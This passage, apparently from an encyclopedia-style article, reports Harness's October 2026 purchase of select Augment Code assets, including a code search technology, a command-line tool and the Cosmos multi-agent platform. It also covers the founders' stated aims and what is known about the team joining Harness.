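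On 8 October 2026 Harness, which makes software for testing and releasing code, announced that it had bought parts of the business. Harness (2026) describes the purchase as "select Augment Code assets", though its headline refers to acquiring the company. *Harness acquires Augment Code to bridge software engineering from idea to deployment* (Dotson, 2026) lists the code search technology, a command-line tool for programmers, and Cosmos, a platform for coordinating several AI agents. Harness planned to keep Cosmos as a product under its own name and connect it to the agents it already sold for testing, security and release.

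High running costs may have made a sale more attractive, but Ostrovsky explained joining Harness as the next step in Augment's original goal of bringing AI to the whole process of developing software. Gur-Ari had similarly told Cerebral Valley that in the following year he wanted agents to take over more of the work around writing code.

Dotson reports that Augment's team would join Harness, but it is unclear whether Gur-Ari, a co-founder, joined.
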